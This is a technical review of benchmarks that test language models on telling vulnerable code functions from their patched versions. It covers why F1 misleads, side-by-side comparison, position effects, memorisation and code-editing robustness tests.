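GPT-5.2 has the highest F1 in the table but one of the lowest pair-correct rates, because it usually flags both versions as vulnerable. Out of 1,000 pairs, it judged both versions correctly in 111, flagged both in 819, cleared both in 51 and got both wrong in 19.

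To get F1, we have to break up the pairs and count functions. GPT-5.2 flagged 111 + 819 = 930 of the 1,000 vulnerable versions and missed the other 70. It also flagged 819 + 19 = 838 of the 1,000 patched versions. Its recall is therefore 93.0%, its precision is 930 out of 1,768, or 52.6%, and

$$F1=\frac{2\cdot 930}{2\cdot 930+838+70}=0.672$$

Most of the correct detections in this sum come from the 819 pairs in which GPT-5.2 flagged both the vulnerable function and its patch. Those pairs add nothing to the net score, which is 0.111 − 0.019 = 0.092. GPT-5.2's F1 is half a point higher than the 0.667 that a program would get on the same data by flagging every function.

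A short formula covers all the models. Let *p* be the flag rate and *N* the net score. Recall and the false alarm rate on patched functions average *p* and differ by *N*, so recall is *p* + *N*/2. On a set made up entirely of pairs, that gives

$$F1=\frac{2p+N}{1+2p}$$

With *N* = 0, this is the formula for the fixed-rate detector. Among the seven models, the flag rate *p* ranges from 0.48 to 0.88, which at a net score of zero would be enough to move F1 from 0.49 to 0.64. The net scores range from 0.026 to 0.217, and at a typical flag rate, going from the lowest to the highest adds only about 0.08 to F1. Grok 4.3's net score is more than twice GPT-5.2's, but their F1 scores are almost the same because GPT-5.2 flags more code.

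Results on the other five sets were similar. Across all 42 combinations of model and set, pair-correct rates were between 6% and 25%, and F1 was between 0.36 and 0.68. F1 had a rank correlation of +0.86 with the both-flagged rate (95% interval +0.74 to +0.92) and +0.16 with the pair-correct rate (95% interval −0.16 to +0.46). GPT-5.2 had or tied for the highest F1 on five of the six sets, yet it never placed above fifth on pair-correct. Qwen3-Coder had the lowest F1 on every set, mostly because it flags so little. Its pair-correct rate was higher than GPT-5.2's on three sets and lower on the other three.

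Other teams had already published results that show the same gap. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite a result on JitVul, where GPT-4o had an F1 of 66% but got 1% of pairs right. On CWE-Trace, another set of pairs, models ranging from 4 billion parameters up to GPT-4.1 Mini were 49% to 54% accurate.

These tables don't reliably rank the models, because a three-point difference between two models on a 200-pair set is within the noise. Cichoń and Dmitruk compared models with adjacent pair-correct scores on each set and could tell them apart in only 3 of 36 comparisons. Comparisons with earlier results are also rough, because prompts and samples differ. On 200 pairs from PrimeVul, the seven models got 7% to 18% right, no clear improvement on GPT-4's 12.9% two years earlier. But Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-R1 had higher net scores than GPT-4, at 0.14 each against 0.046.

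### The same answer before and after the patch

Cichoń and Dmitruk tested 68 models, including open ones, on the 1,000 pooled pairs. For 37 models, all of them open, the 95% interval of the net score includes zero, so the results do not show that the patch affected their answers in the right direction. The seven commercially served models all had net scores above zero, although DeepSeek-V3.2's was only just above. With 1,000 pairs, the intervals typically extend two or three points on each side, so some of the 37 may have an ability too small for the test to detect.

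These 37 models otherwise differ widely. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B flagged 3% of functions and had an F1 of 0.06. DeepHat-V1-7B, which its developers tuned for security work, flagged nearly all of them and had an F1 of 0.67. Neither could tell a vulnerable function from its repaired version.

Size helped less than one might expect. Qwen3.6-27B, with 27 billion parameters, had a net score of 0.205, close to Grok's 0.217. The seven models tuned for security scored between −0.03 and +0.04, so the tuning didn't seem to help. One of them, OpenVul-Qwen3-4B-GRPO, is a version of Qwen3-4B trained to detect vulnerabilities. With Cichoń and Dmitruk's prompt, this training raised the share of functions flagged from 40% to 96% and lowered the share of pairs judged correctly from 18.1% to 4.4%. F1 still rose from 0.50 to 0.67, so the training would look successful by F1 alone.

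A net score near zero could mean that a model answers roughly at random. Cichoń and Dmitruk checked this by comparing each model with a fixed-rate detector with the same flag rate. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 63% of functions. If its two answers for a pair were independent, it would flag both versions of about 40% of pairs and clear both versions of about 14%. The actual figures were 53% and 27%. For 64 of the 68 models, the two answers agreed more often than independence predicts, by more than chance would explain. Three of the remaining four flagged almost every function, which leaves no room for extra agreement.

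Gemma 3 12B is an extreme case. It gave the vulnerable and patched versions the same answer in 93% of pairs. In the rest, it labeled both versions correctly 35 times and both incorrectly 35 times.

The extra agreement must come from the text that the two versions share, since that text differs from one pair to the next but is the same within a pair. A general tendency to flag code can't explain it, because the comparison already allows for each model's flag rate, and neither can the prompt or the sampling settings, which were the same for every function. By the variance formula given earlier, the median excess of 0.055 means that a model's chance of flagging a function varies between pairs with a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points. The code therefore does influence the models' answers, but usually through features that the patch didn't change.

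Cichoń and Dmitruk's further claim that the shared text determines the verdicts is too strong for the better models. Opus gave the two versions different answers in 196 pairs and got 177 of those pairs right, or 90%. The share was 87% for Grok and 85% for GPT-5.2, compared with 65% for Qwen3-8B, 59% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 61% for GPT-4 on PrimeVul. The stronger recent models seldom give the two versions different answers, but when they do, they usually label both correctly. A learned association between added checks and safe code would have the same effect without any reasoning about control flow or data dependence.

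The agreement also doesn't show which part of the shared text matters. A model that flags both the unchecked copy and the early check from the first section may be reacting to the name `store_name`, the call to `memcpy`, or the small fixed buffer. A model can also flag both versions because the function's callers are missing from the input or because the patched version has a second flaw, so not all of the agreement reflects a weakness in the model.

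The study also leaves open how much the flag rates reflect the models themselves rather than the prompt. Cichoń and Dmitruk used only one prompt, and a different wording might make GPT-5.2 flag fewer functions. They did vary how the verdict was extracted and how long the output could be, and neither changed pair scores much for most models.

### Recent flaws in Linux and Chromium

Five of the six sets rely at least partly on public data older than the models, so some of the fixes may have been in the models' training data. Lu and Lagaisse (2025), in *From Lab to Reality*, tried to avoid this with a new dataset, VentiVul. They took the first 100 suitable CVE records for the Linux kernel and the first 100 for Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, from those published on or after May 1, 2025. All four language models in the study were released before that date, although their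 training data is not public.

Lu and Lagaisse checked every record and its fix by hand, then paired each vulnerable function with its repaired version. This gave 263 pairs, 116 from Linux and 147 from Chromium. They also collected the other functions in the same files, for a total of 13,326 functions, of which about 2% are vulnerable.

Some fixes are tiny. One in the Linux networking code adds a single asterisk, so that the program uses the size of a piece of data instead of the size of the pointer to it. Another changes two functions in different files to stop the kernel from using memory it has already released. VentiVul labels both functions as vulnerable, though the flaw may not be visible in either one alone. PrimeVul's labelling rules would leave out many cases like this, so VentiVul probably contains more pairs than PrimeVul that no detector could decide from the code shown.

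The four language models were Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mistral Small 24B. Each judged one function at a time under three prompts: a plain question, a question with labelled examples, and a list of points to consider step by step. Lu and Lagaisse also tested two older detectors, LineVul and the graph-based ReVeal, after training each on four datasets.

No detector got more than 15 pairs right. Mistral with examples and DeepSeek with the plain question each got 5.7% of pairs right, and the best versions of LineVul and ReVeal got 5.3%. Lu and Lagaisse do not give reversed rates, but the net score cannot exceed the pair-correct rate, so it was below 0.06 for every model.

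They also counted how many of the 200 CVEs each detector caught, counting a CVE as caught if the detector flagged at least one of its vulnerable functions. When trained on Devign's data, LineVul caught all 200 but got no pair right, because it flagged nearly every function in the files. A security team that measured only the share of known vulnerabilities caught would have chosen the least informative detector in the study.

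Some model answers contained no readable label, so Lu and Lagaisse scored everything twice, once leaving those answers out and once counting them as errors. The choice made little difference to the results for pairs. The largest effect was on Qwen3-30B-A3B with the step-by-step prompt, which got 5 pairs right, or 2.5% of the pairs with two readable labels and 1.9% of all pairs. Those figures imply that about a quarter of its pairs had at least one answer without a readable label. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with the same prompt, the rate was 1.7% with those answers left out and 1.5% with them counted as errors. With the plain question, no model's rate changed by more than 0.03 percentage points.

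F1 on whole files depended much more on how unusable answers were counted. With the step-by-step prompt, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 8.2% when they were left out and 3.0% when they counted as errors. In the second case, an unusable answer about a safe function counts as a false alarm. The files contain some 13,000 safe functions and 263 vulnerable ones, so even a small share of unusable answers can produce more false alarms than there are vulnerable functions. For comparison, flagging every function in VentiVul would give an F1 of about 3.9%.

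The step-by-step results are weak evidence about reasoning. Lu and Lagaisse limited each answer to 384 tokens and turned off the thinking mode of Qwen3-30B-A3B, in which the model works through a problem at length before answering. Cichoń and Dmitruk allowed most models 32,768 tokens. The low scores on VentiVul may therefore reflect older and smaller models that could reason only briefly before answering, as well as harder pairs and code the models had not seen before.

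### Newer models

The most recent model with a published independent paired result seems to be Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. *MetaVul* (Ceka, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 430 PrimeVul pairs to study the harness, the program that writes a model's prompt and reads its answer. An AI agent rewrote the harness over several rounds, using results on 202 other pairs as feedback. During the test, the model saw one function per call and had no tools or memory of earlier calls.

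A harness developed with the older Opus 4.6 raised the pair-correct rate of Opus 5 by 14.7 points. Ceka and colleagues give this as a factor of 1.7, which implies a rise from roughly 21% to 36%. The lower rate is only a little above the best result in Cichoń and Dmitruk's PrimeVul sample, and the higher rate is about twice that result.

Part of a gain like this can come from flagging fewer functions, as the formulas for the fixed-rate detector show. The best harnesses did flag 31% to 49% fewer functions on the pairs that guided the rewriting. But this cannot explain a rate of 36%. A detector that ignores the patch gets at most 25% of pairs right, unless it gives the two versions different answers more often than chance would, and none of Cichoń and Dmitruk's 68 models did that. So with the better harness, Opus 5 must have been responding to at least some of the patches.

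Ceka and colleagues report enough detail on GPT-4o to separate the two effects. On all 435 pairs in their PrimeVul test set, a new harness raised the number of correct pairs from 74 to 103. The number of reversed pairs, calculated from recall and the false alarm rate, rose from 56 to 61. The net score therefore rose from 0.041 to 0.097, so most of the improvement was real, but accuracy was still only 55%.

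Small specialised models have also improved. In *PatchCon*, Lu, Rostami Mazrae and Lagaisse (2026) trained one on vulnerable functions and their patches. It got 33% of a set of Linux kernel pairs right, compared with 21% for the best earlier method they reran. There seem to be no published results of this kind for GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4, so it is not known how often the strongest current models give a function and its repaired version the same answer.

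## Tests that show the model both versions at once

A model that sees both versions in one query only has to decide which is safer, not whether either is safe on its own. Many models are far better at this comparison. DeepSeek-R1 got 17% of pairs right in Cichoń and Dmitruk's PrimeVul sample, where it judged each version separately. When Gao and colleagues showed the versions together in TREAT, also using PrimeVul pairs, two releases of DeepSeek-R1 got 72.5% and 81.7% right. The samples and prompts differed, but hardly enough to explain a gap that large.

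### TREAT's conclusion and its table

Gao and colleagues tested 26 models. Newer models have since surpassed all of them. They drew 200 single functions from PrimeVul, about half of them vulnerable, and 200 pairs, each containing a vulnerable function and its patched version. For each task, they took a prompt from Ding and colleagues, had GPT-4o paraphrase it twice, and averaged the results over the three wordings.

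They conclude that models which do well on single functions often rely on surface cues that do not carry over to comparison. They also report "generally low P-C scores across the board" and say that even the top models show a marked drop in balanced accuracy on pairs. Their results support only part of this. The last column below, calculated from the others, shows how often a model was correct when it gave the two versions in a pair different labels.

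| Model | Single-function accuracy | Single-function F1 | Pair-correct | Both-flagged | Both-cleared | Reversed | Right when labels differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59.8% | 61.7% | 90.8% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 7.0% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.5% | 61.6% | 81.7% | 12.0% | 2.2% | 4.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 67.3% | 69.2% | 80.3% | 13.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47.7% | 57.9% | 77.7% | 9.2% | 5.2% | 8.0% | 91% |
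| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.5% | 73.7% | 73.3% | 18.0% | 2.8% | 5.8% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5% | 68.1% | 25.6% | 72.4% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 94% |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.8% | 15.1% | 13.0% | 1.8% | 37.4% | 47.9% | 21% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.3% | 67.0% | 12.8% | 0.5% | 79.3% | 7.4% | 63% |

Pair-correct rates run from 9.3% to 90.8% across the 26 models, with a median of 52%, and ten models exceed 70%. Accuracy was higher on pairs than on single functions for 20 of the models, and the average rose from 56% to 69%. The top models did not lose accuracy on pairs. GPT-4.1's net score means that it labelled about 92% of the functions in its pairs correctly, compared with 59.8% of the single functions.

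The table supports the claim that skill on single functions poorly predicts skill at comparison. Across the 26 models, the rank correlation between single-function F1 and the pair-correct rate is 0.26, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.14 to +0.59. With accuracy in place of F1, the correlation is 0.20. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did no better than chance on single functions, yet it got more than three quarters of the pairs right. Llama-3.3-70B had the third-highest single-function accuracy but the second-lowest pair-correct rate. Noise probably weakens the correlation somewhat, because 20 of the models have single-function accuracies between 50% and 62%, and a score on 200 functions is uncertain by several points.

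Another TREAT test, code reasoning, predicts the paired results much better. Models work out what a short Python or Java program will output, or find an input that produces a given output. Their scores have a rank correlation of 0.69 with the pair-correct rate and −0.02 with single-function accuracy. Comparing two versions may therefore draw on some ability to trace what code does. But stronger models may also just be better at working out what a test requires, and the correlation can't separate the two explanations.

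Gao and colleagues' surface-cue explanation goes beyond what the table shows. They did not remove or alter any cues in this task, so they could not tell whether the answers depended on them. The explanation also fits only models like Llama-3.3-70B, which did moderately well on single functions and badly on pairs, and not GPT-4.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did the opposite.

Low pair-correct rates also have more than one cause. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged both versions as vulnerable in 72.4% of pairs, but when it gave them different labels, it was right 94% of the time, about as often as GPT-5. It seems able to tell the versions apart but biased against labeling the patched one safe. Llama-3.3-70B labeled both versions safe in 79.3% of pairs and was right in only 63% of the rest, so it is strongly biased toward "safe" and also poor at comparing the versions.

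### What a side-by-side query gives away

The most obvious benefit of showing both versions is that it exposes the difference between them. A function in PrimeVul can run to hundreds of lines, and the fix may change only one.

Seeing both versions at once also means the model doesn't need a threshold. When it judges each version separately, it has to decide how much risk is enough to call a function vulnerable, and it may give both the same verdict even if it rates one as slightly riskier. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) provides some evidence of such hidden differences. It reports that a classifier reading models' internal activations ranked the vulnerable version above its fix in 61% to 67% of pairs, while the models' written verdicts were the same for both.

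A model may also infer that exactly one version is vulnerable, since there would be little reason to show two nearly identical functions otherwise. GPT-4.1 gave the two versions different labels in 97.8% of pairs, as expected if it had made this assumption. A model that makes the assumption and then guesses gets half the pairs right, compared with a quarter if it guesses each label independently. The median TREAT model got 52% right, close to the result of guessing with this assumption, although many models below the median evidently did not make it.

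A model that sees both versions only has to tell which came later, and it can do that from the form of the change. Anyone who has seen a few security fixes would pick the early check from the first section as the patch over the unchecked copy, without asking whether it works. Assuming that the shorter version is vulnerable would work almost as well. That rule scores 87.5% on Cichoń and Dmitruk's pooled pairs, and only GPT-4.1 beat that score in TREAT. The comparison is loose because the pairs differ, though the pooled set includes many from PrimeVul.

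Such cues fail when a patch removes code. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a simple model on the frequencies of the words and symbols in a function. It ranked the vulnerable version of each pair first in 73% of pairs overall, but in only 45% of those whose patch made the function shorter. Gao and colleagues do not give the same breakdown for GPT-4.1 or GPT-5. A harder test would pair the early check with the late check, because the two versions contain the same words and have the same length. It would also include some pairs in which neither version is vulnerable, so that a model could not assume that exactly one version was vulnerable.

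### Which version comes first

When a query contains two functions, a model may tend to pick the first or the second regardless of content. Gao and colleagues do not report which order they used or whether they varied it. This information is also missing from the description of the data they released (Code-TREAT's *PrimeVul Original Test Dataset*) and from the Code TREAT project page.

Showing the two versions in a fixed order would undermine even the net score. Suppose a model always labels one function vulnerable and the other safe, and picks the first as vulnerable with probability *q*, without reading either. If the order is random, half its pairs are correct and half reversed, so its net score is zero. If the vulnerable version always comes first, its pair-correct rate is *q* and its reversed rate is 1 − *q*, so its net score is 2*q* − 1. A model that always picked the first function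 would then get a perfect score. Averaging over three prompts would not help if all three used the same order.

The weakest models reversed the labels more often than they got them right. GPT-3.5 gave the two versions different labels in 61% of pairs, and about four fifths of those were backwards. Llama-3.1-8B reversed the labels in 33.5% of pairs and got both right in 9.3%. A model that could not compare the versions would produce about as many correct pairs as reversed ones, and so would a model that preferred one position when the order was random. The order may have been fixed, with these models tending to label whichever version was in the patched code's position as vulnerable. Or they may have taken the code added by the patch as a sign of danger. Swapping the versions and asking again would distinguish the two explanations.

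No published study seems to have run such a test on vulnerable-patched pairs. The closest evidence comes from other tasks, and it is mixed on whether the order of the code affects the result. *Order Matters!* (2024) tested GPT-4o Mini on finding the faulty method in a list of methods from a Java program. In the least favourable order, the model found 30.3% of the bugs, well below its result in the most favourable one. Renaming the methods did not remove the effect, so memory of the programs was not the cause. But when the model received the methods in groups of ten, the gap between the two orders shrank to about two points, 39.3% against 41.5%. This suggests that order should matter little for a list of two.

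*Tampered ML* (2026) suggests otherwise. It tested whether models could tell an original machine-learning paper from a tampered version, with each pair shown in both orders. Models often picked the original in only one order, and often this was the order with the original first. These successes were mostly not lucky guesses. When the more capable models were right in only one order, they identified the real problem in their explanations in more than 86% of cases. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 92%, despite having one of the clearest position effects. A model can therefore have a sound reason for its choice in one order and still choose wrongly in the other. If the same holds for code, TREAT's high scores reflect real skill, but a fixed order could have made them higher or lower than they would be if each pair were tested in both orders.

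### Judging a change without knowing that it is a fix

Security-patch detection gives the model somewhat less help than a side-by-side test. The model sees a commit as a diff, a listing of the removed and added lines with a few lines around them, and decides whether it fixes a vulnerability. The model can see what changed and which version came first. But most commits in the test don't fix vulnerabilities, so the model can't assume that this one does. Security teams want such a detector because many projects publish a fix weeks before the advisory, or never publish an advisory.

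*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection* (Loose, Bienhüls and colleagues, 2026) merged 20 datasets with more than 180,000 commits and used them to train 270 models ranging from 125 million to 80 billion parameters. One of its first experiments varied what the model could read. The results below are for CodeBERT on C and C++ commits, about a third of which are labeled "fix". The last column shows the share of fixes CodeBERT missed when it could wrongly flag at most 0.5% of the other commits.

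| CodeBERT sees | F1, random split | F1, unseen projects | Fixes missed, unseen projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code change and commit message | 0.88 | 0.76 | 69% |
| Commit message only | 0.86 | 0.77 | 67% |
| Code change only | 0.64 | 0.53 | 99% |

Nearly all of the useful information comes from the developer's commit message. When CodeBERT is given only the code change, its F1 on unseen projects is barely higher than the 0.49 that flagging every commit would score. A message may well mention the flaw, and the fixes in some of the source datasets were found by searching messages for keywords, so a model that reads the messages is partly reproducing the labelling method.

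Larger models did better, but not well enough for practical use. Loose and colleagues also built a set in which every fix has a CVE record. On its unseen projects, Qwen3-Coder-Next, the 80-billion-parameter model, had an F1 of 0.70 when given only the code change, and it missed 81% of fixes under the same 0.5% limit on false alarms. Every fine-tuned model without access to messages missed at least 80%. GLM-4.7, a larger model that they prompted without training, had an F1 of 0.61 when it answered directly and 0.59 when it reasoned first. These figures can't be compared directly with TREAT's, because the models differ and the 0.5% limit is strict. They do show that seeing the change does not by itself make the judgement easy.

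Some of the errors come from wrong labels. Two experts reviewed 200 commits, and a third settled disagreements. They accepted 91% of the fixes that had a CVE record but only 29% of those without one. The second figure rises to 67% if any change that touches a security-relevant pattern counts as a fix. One commit labelled as a fix enlarges the area of memory that a program clears, but the program overwrites all of that memory before using it, so there was nothing to exploit.

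Missing context explains many of the other errors. Of the CVE-linked fixes that Qwen3-Coder-Next missed in a sample of 50, 54% had no decisive evidence in the diff. One fix for Heimdal, an implementation of the Kerberos login protocol, corrects a check in one function, but the crash it prevents would occur in another, unchanged function. The false alarms tended to be changes that looked like security fixes but did not prevent an exploitable flaw. The model apparently recognised what a fix looks like, which would be enough to choose the patched version in most side-by-side pairs.

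Giving the models more code did not solve the problem. Loose and colleagues replaced the neighbouring lines in each diff with statements connected to the change by control flow or data dependence, and found no consistent gain. RepoSPD, a system that adds related code from across the repository, raised F1 from 0.59 to 0.66 over the model it builds on, but it still missed 91% of fixes under the strict limit. The added statements may have been the wrong ones, or the models may have been unable to use them.

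A model that is shown the change may also identify the patched version by remembering the fix, without analysing either one. When Loose and colleagues gave diffs to Claude Opus 4.7 without web access or other tools, it repeatedly replied with the correct CVE or commit identifier. PrimeVul's pairs come from public commits that predate most of the models in TREAT, so some of those models' correct answers may also come from memory.

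## Experiments that edit the code and watch the answer

The two versions in a vulnerable-patched pair differ in whatever way the developer's fix required. Researchers can also edit the code themselves, choosing exactly what changes, to test a specific suspicion, for example that a detector relies on function names.

### Two edits with opposite right answers

A semantics-preserving edit should leave a detector's answer as it was, and a label-changing edit should reverse it. Take the crude rule from the first section, which labels a function safe if it contains a comparison with the buffer's size. Someone could add a comparison that does nothing to the unchecked copy:

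```c
    if (n > sizeof buf) { }
    memcpy(buf, src, n);
```

The braces are empty, so the program runs as before and an attacker can still overflow the buffer, but the crude rule now labels the function safe. The rule also fails the second test, because it labels the function safe whether the check comes early or late.

| Detector | After a semantics-preserving edit | After a label-changing edit |
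|---|---|---|
| Follows what the code does | Same answer (right) | New answer (right) |
| Relies on a surface cue | New answer if the edit touches the cue (wrong) | Same answer if the edit leaves the cue alone (wrong) |
| Always gives one answer | Same answer (right) | Same answer (wrong) |

Neither test is enough alone. A detector that flags everything looks perfectly robust in the first test, and only the second shows the problem. The first test also reveals reliance on a cue only if the edit changes that cue. For example, renaming `store_name` would not affect the crude rule, so a detector that used the rule would still pass.

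Most studies report the change in accuracy, which can greatly understate the effect of an edit. If an edit turns 10% of answers from right to wrong and 8% from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only two points even though 18% of the answers changed.

### Eleven harmless edits and six small models

Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, turned the two tests into two algorithms. They applied both to six small pretrained models that they fine-tuned as classifiers: UniXcoder, CoTexT, GraphCodeBERT, CodeBERT, VulBERTa and PLBart. Five of the six ranked near the top of a public leaderboard at the time. The results are now dated, but later studies still use the design.

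Algorithm 1 measures how semantics-preserving edits affect a model's score. It trains a model on unedited functions and scores it on unedited test functions, then applies one edit to every test function and scores the model again. Next, it trains a new model on functions with the same edit and tests it on functions with a different edit. It repeats this for every edit and averages the changes in score.

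Risse and Böhme used eleven edits. Two rename the function or its parameters, and one reorders the parameters. Others insert white space, a comment, code that never runs, or a call to a new function that does nothing useful. One removes all comments, one moves the function's body into a separate function, and one pastes in code from the training set as a comment. The last applies one of the other ten, chosen at random for each function. The table shows the averages for the six models on the Devign and VulDeePecker data.

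| Training functions | Test functions | Devign, accuracy | VulDeePecker, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 65.7% | 87% |
| Original | Edited | −2.5 points | −4.3 points |
| Edited | Edited the same way | −0.7 points | −0.8 points |
| Edited | Edited another way | −3.2 points | −5.9 points |

The edits lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, which is about a fifth of the models' gain over always answering "safe", a strategy that would be about 54% accurate on Devign.

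Renaming, adding white space and removing comments each lowered accuracy by about one point or less. Reordering the parameters lowered it by 2.3 to 10.6 points, depending on the model, and adding the extra function lowered it by 1.8 to 18.1 points.

Training on edited functions recovered about two thirds of the lost performance, but only when the test used the same edit. Risse and Böhme conclude that the models overfit to the particular edit. A model trained only on functions with renamed parameters can learn to handle odd parameter names, but its training doesn't show that an extra function call is irrelevant too, so it doesn't learn the general rule that only behaviour matters.

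The extra fall in the last row may also occur because Algorithm 1 replaces the original functions with edited ones, so the model trains on one kind of altered code and is tested on another. When Risse and Böhme trained on a random mix of edits that left out the one used in the test, accuracy partly recovered. Some of that recovery probably came from similar edits in the mix, since three of the eleven edits add or remove comments.

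### VulnPatchPairs

The edits in Algorithm 2 are real patches, which change a function's label. Risse and Böhme took the vulnerable functions in Devign and extracted the repaired version of each from the projects' histories. The result, VulnPatchPairs, has 26,200 functions, half of them vulnerable. They also read 100 of the functions labelled vulnerable and judged 68 to be vulnerable and 23 not. They could not decide on the other nine within ten minutes each.

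The algorithm trains one model on Devign and one on the pairs, then tests each on both. These are the average accuracies:

| Trained on | Tested on Devign | Tested on VulnPatchPairs |
|---|---|---|
| Devign | 65.7% | 43.4% |
| VulnPatchPairs | 55.9% | 59.8% |

Risse and Böhme conclude that models trained on ordinary data cannot tell vulnerable functions from their patches. This fits the results for CoTexT, PLBart and VulBERTa, which were between 50% and 53% accurate on the pairs, but not the results for the other three models. CodeBERT, for example, was only 29.4% accurate, far below chance, so it did respond to the patches but mostly labelled them backwards.

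Reversing all of CodeBERT's answers would have given an accuracy of 70.6%, better than any model trained on the pairs. Risse and Böhme don't explain this. The model may have learned to treat added checks as a sign of vulnerability. A difference in formatting between the two halves of the dataset is a less likely explanation, because the models trained on the pairs could have learned to use it, yet they did not get far above 60%. The average of 43.4% combines this anomaly with three results close to chance, so those three results are better evidence than the average.

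### SecLLMHolmes: names, white space and library calls

In *Can Large Language Models Identify And Reason About Security Vulnerabilities?* (December 2023), Ullah, Han and colleagues applied similar tests to eight chat models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, two versions of Google's PaLM 2, three sizes of CodeLlama, and StarChat. Their framework, SecLLMHolmes, has 228 short programs in C and Python. Forty-eight are handwritten, in pairs of a vulnerable program and its patch, and 30 are the vulnerable and patched code for 15 real CVEs from 2023. The other 150 are edited copies of handwritten programs.

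The models had to decide whether the code contained a named weakness, which is easier than answering an open question. GPT-4 did best, judging 43 of the 48 handwritten programs correctly under its best prompts. But most models often flagged patched code as vulnerable. On the hardest pairs for buffer overflow and SQL injection, GPT-4 flagged both the vulnerable and patched versions in all ten runs at each of six temperature settings, which control how random a model's answers are.

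GPT-4's answers were less stable on an easier overflow. At temperature zero, which should make answers nearly repeatable, it found the flaw in zero to eight of ten runs, depending on the prompt. The prompt that produced eight differed from the one that produced zero only by including a statement that the model was a helpful assistant. A changed answer after a code edit therefore means little unless the researchers also know how often the answer changes without an edit.

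Ullah and colleagues report that simple changes to names or library calls led to wrong answers in 26% of cases for PaLM 2 and 17% for GPT-4. Adding white space also turned some right answers wrong. With one of its three prompts, GPT-3.5 failed on 2 of 12 programs after this edit. The effect is small, but it is very unlikely to be random variation, because GPT-3.5's answers had been fully repeatable at temperature zero.

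A more informative edit added a sanitising function to vulnerable code without removing the flaw, like the late check in the first section. GPT-4 went from right to wrong on five of nine programs when the prompt included worked examples. It made no such switch when given the plain question, or step-by-step instructions without examples. Each worked example came with its patch, which may have led the model to associate sanitising functions with safe code.

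### SV-TrustEval-C: a flaw in code that never runs

*SV-TrustEval-C* (Li, Branco and colleagues, 2025) generates both kinds of edit automatically. It starts from 377 files in Juliet, the collection of artificial programs. Each file has a safe and an unsafe function. A generator traces which values and conditions affect which statements, then adds branches containing the safe code, the unsafe code, or a stub that does nothing useful. Finally, it fills in the conditions that decide which branch runs.

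The same text can therefore be safe or vulnerable depending on one condition. A variant of `store_name` might contain both the early check and the unchecked copy, with the unchecked copy in a branch that never runs. A detector that flags every unchecked `memcpy` would wrongly call this variant vulnerable. The generator produced 2,583 variants that compile, and the benchmark has 9,401 multiple-choice questions about the code.

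| What the question asks | GPT-4 Turbo | With examples | Llama 3.1 405B | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does changing this value affect that call? | 60.6% | 59.4% | 63.2% | 61.4% |
| Does changing this condition affect that call? | 65.2% | 68.6% | 74.0% | 76.9% |
| Is this variant safe, unsafe or broken? | 41.6% | 52.3% | 45.2% | 62.6% |
| Which condition fixes the flaw and keeps the program working? | 31.2% | 1.5% | 2.7% | 29.1% |
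| Which weakness, if any, does this variant trigger? | 19.6% | 30.5% | 28.9% | 44.0% |

The nine other models mostly did worse. On the third question, most of them scored between 33% and 37%, about what they would get by giving the same answer every time. Many chose "unsafe" even when the flaw was in a branch that never runs. GPT-4 recognised the effect of a condition on a call in 81% of cases when the two were directly linked, but in only 16% when the link had two steps.

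Li, Branco and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns instead of reasoning. The results on dead branches support this, but the set-up made reasoning difficult. The team limited each answer to 50 tokens, so the models had to choose an option almost at once, and left out OpenAI's reasoning model o1 because of its cost. An experienced programmer who had to answer that quickly might also rely on how the code looks.

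The fourth question is especially hard to interpret because GPT-4 and the Llama models often chose the option "unknown". When the generator added more branches that did not affect behaviour, GPT-4's score on the simplest of these questions fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 1.3% to 21.2%. The added branches may mainly have changed how often each model chose "unknown", and neither shift in score looks like a gain or loss of understanding.

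In a side experiment, Llama 3.1 8B labelled 60.7% of the original Juliet functions correctly when given them one at a time, and scored 86.2% when given the safe and unsafe versions together. On the generated variants, the score fell from 36.9% to 12.3% when the versions were shown together. Li, Branco and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised Juliet, which is public and often puts the two versions side by side. But the joint score counts a pair only if every answer is right. Two independent answers, each right 36.9% of the time, would both be right in 13.6% of pairs, so stricter scoring could explain nearly all of the drop on the variants.

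The team repeated the benchmark with 64 pairs from PrimeVul. When asked only whether each function was vulnerable, the three largest models were 47% to 51% accurate.

### Reasoning models

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond True or False*, ran the first test on models that reason at length before answering. They took 100 Juliet programs and removed comments and names that gave away the label. Then they applied edits from a set of 26, including renaming and inserting dead code, to make each program look as different as possible without changing the lines that caused the flaw. Every edited program had to compile, and two people checked that its behaviour had not changed.

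The score is stricter than ordinary F1 because a flag on a vulnerable program counts only if the model also names the right cause. GPT-5 judged this by comparing the model's explanation with a reference. One prompt was open-ended, and the other named the type of weakness. All of these models now have stronger successors.

| Model | Open question: original | Edited | Weakness named: original | Edited |
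|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 89.1% | 72.1% | 88.7% | 65.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.0% | 57.8% | 86.7% | 71.1% |
| Grok-4 | 69.2% | 23.6% | 92.8% | 72.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.1% | 22.9% | 96.0% | 80.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (no long reasoning) | 51.8% | 12.0% | 68.9% | 44.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.0% | 24.1% | 51.5% | 57.8% |

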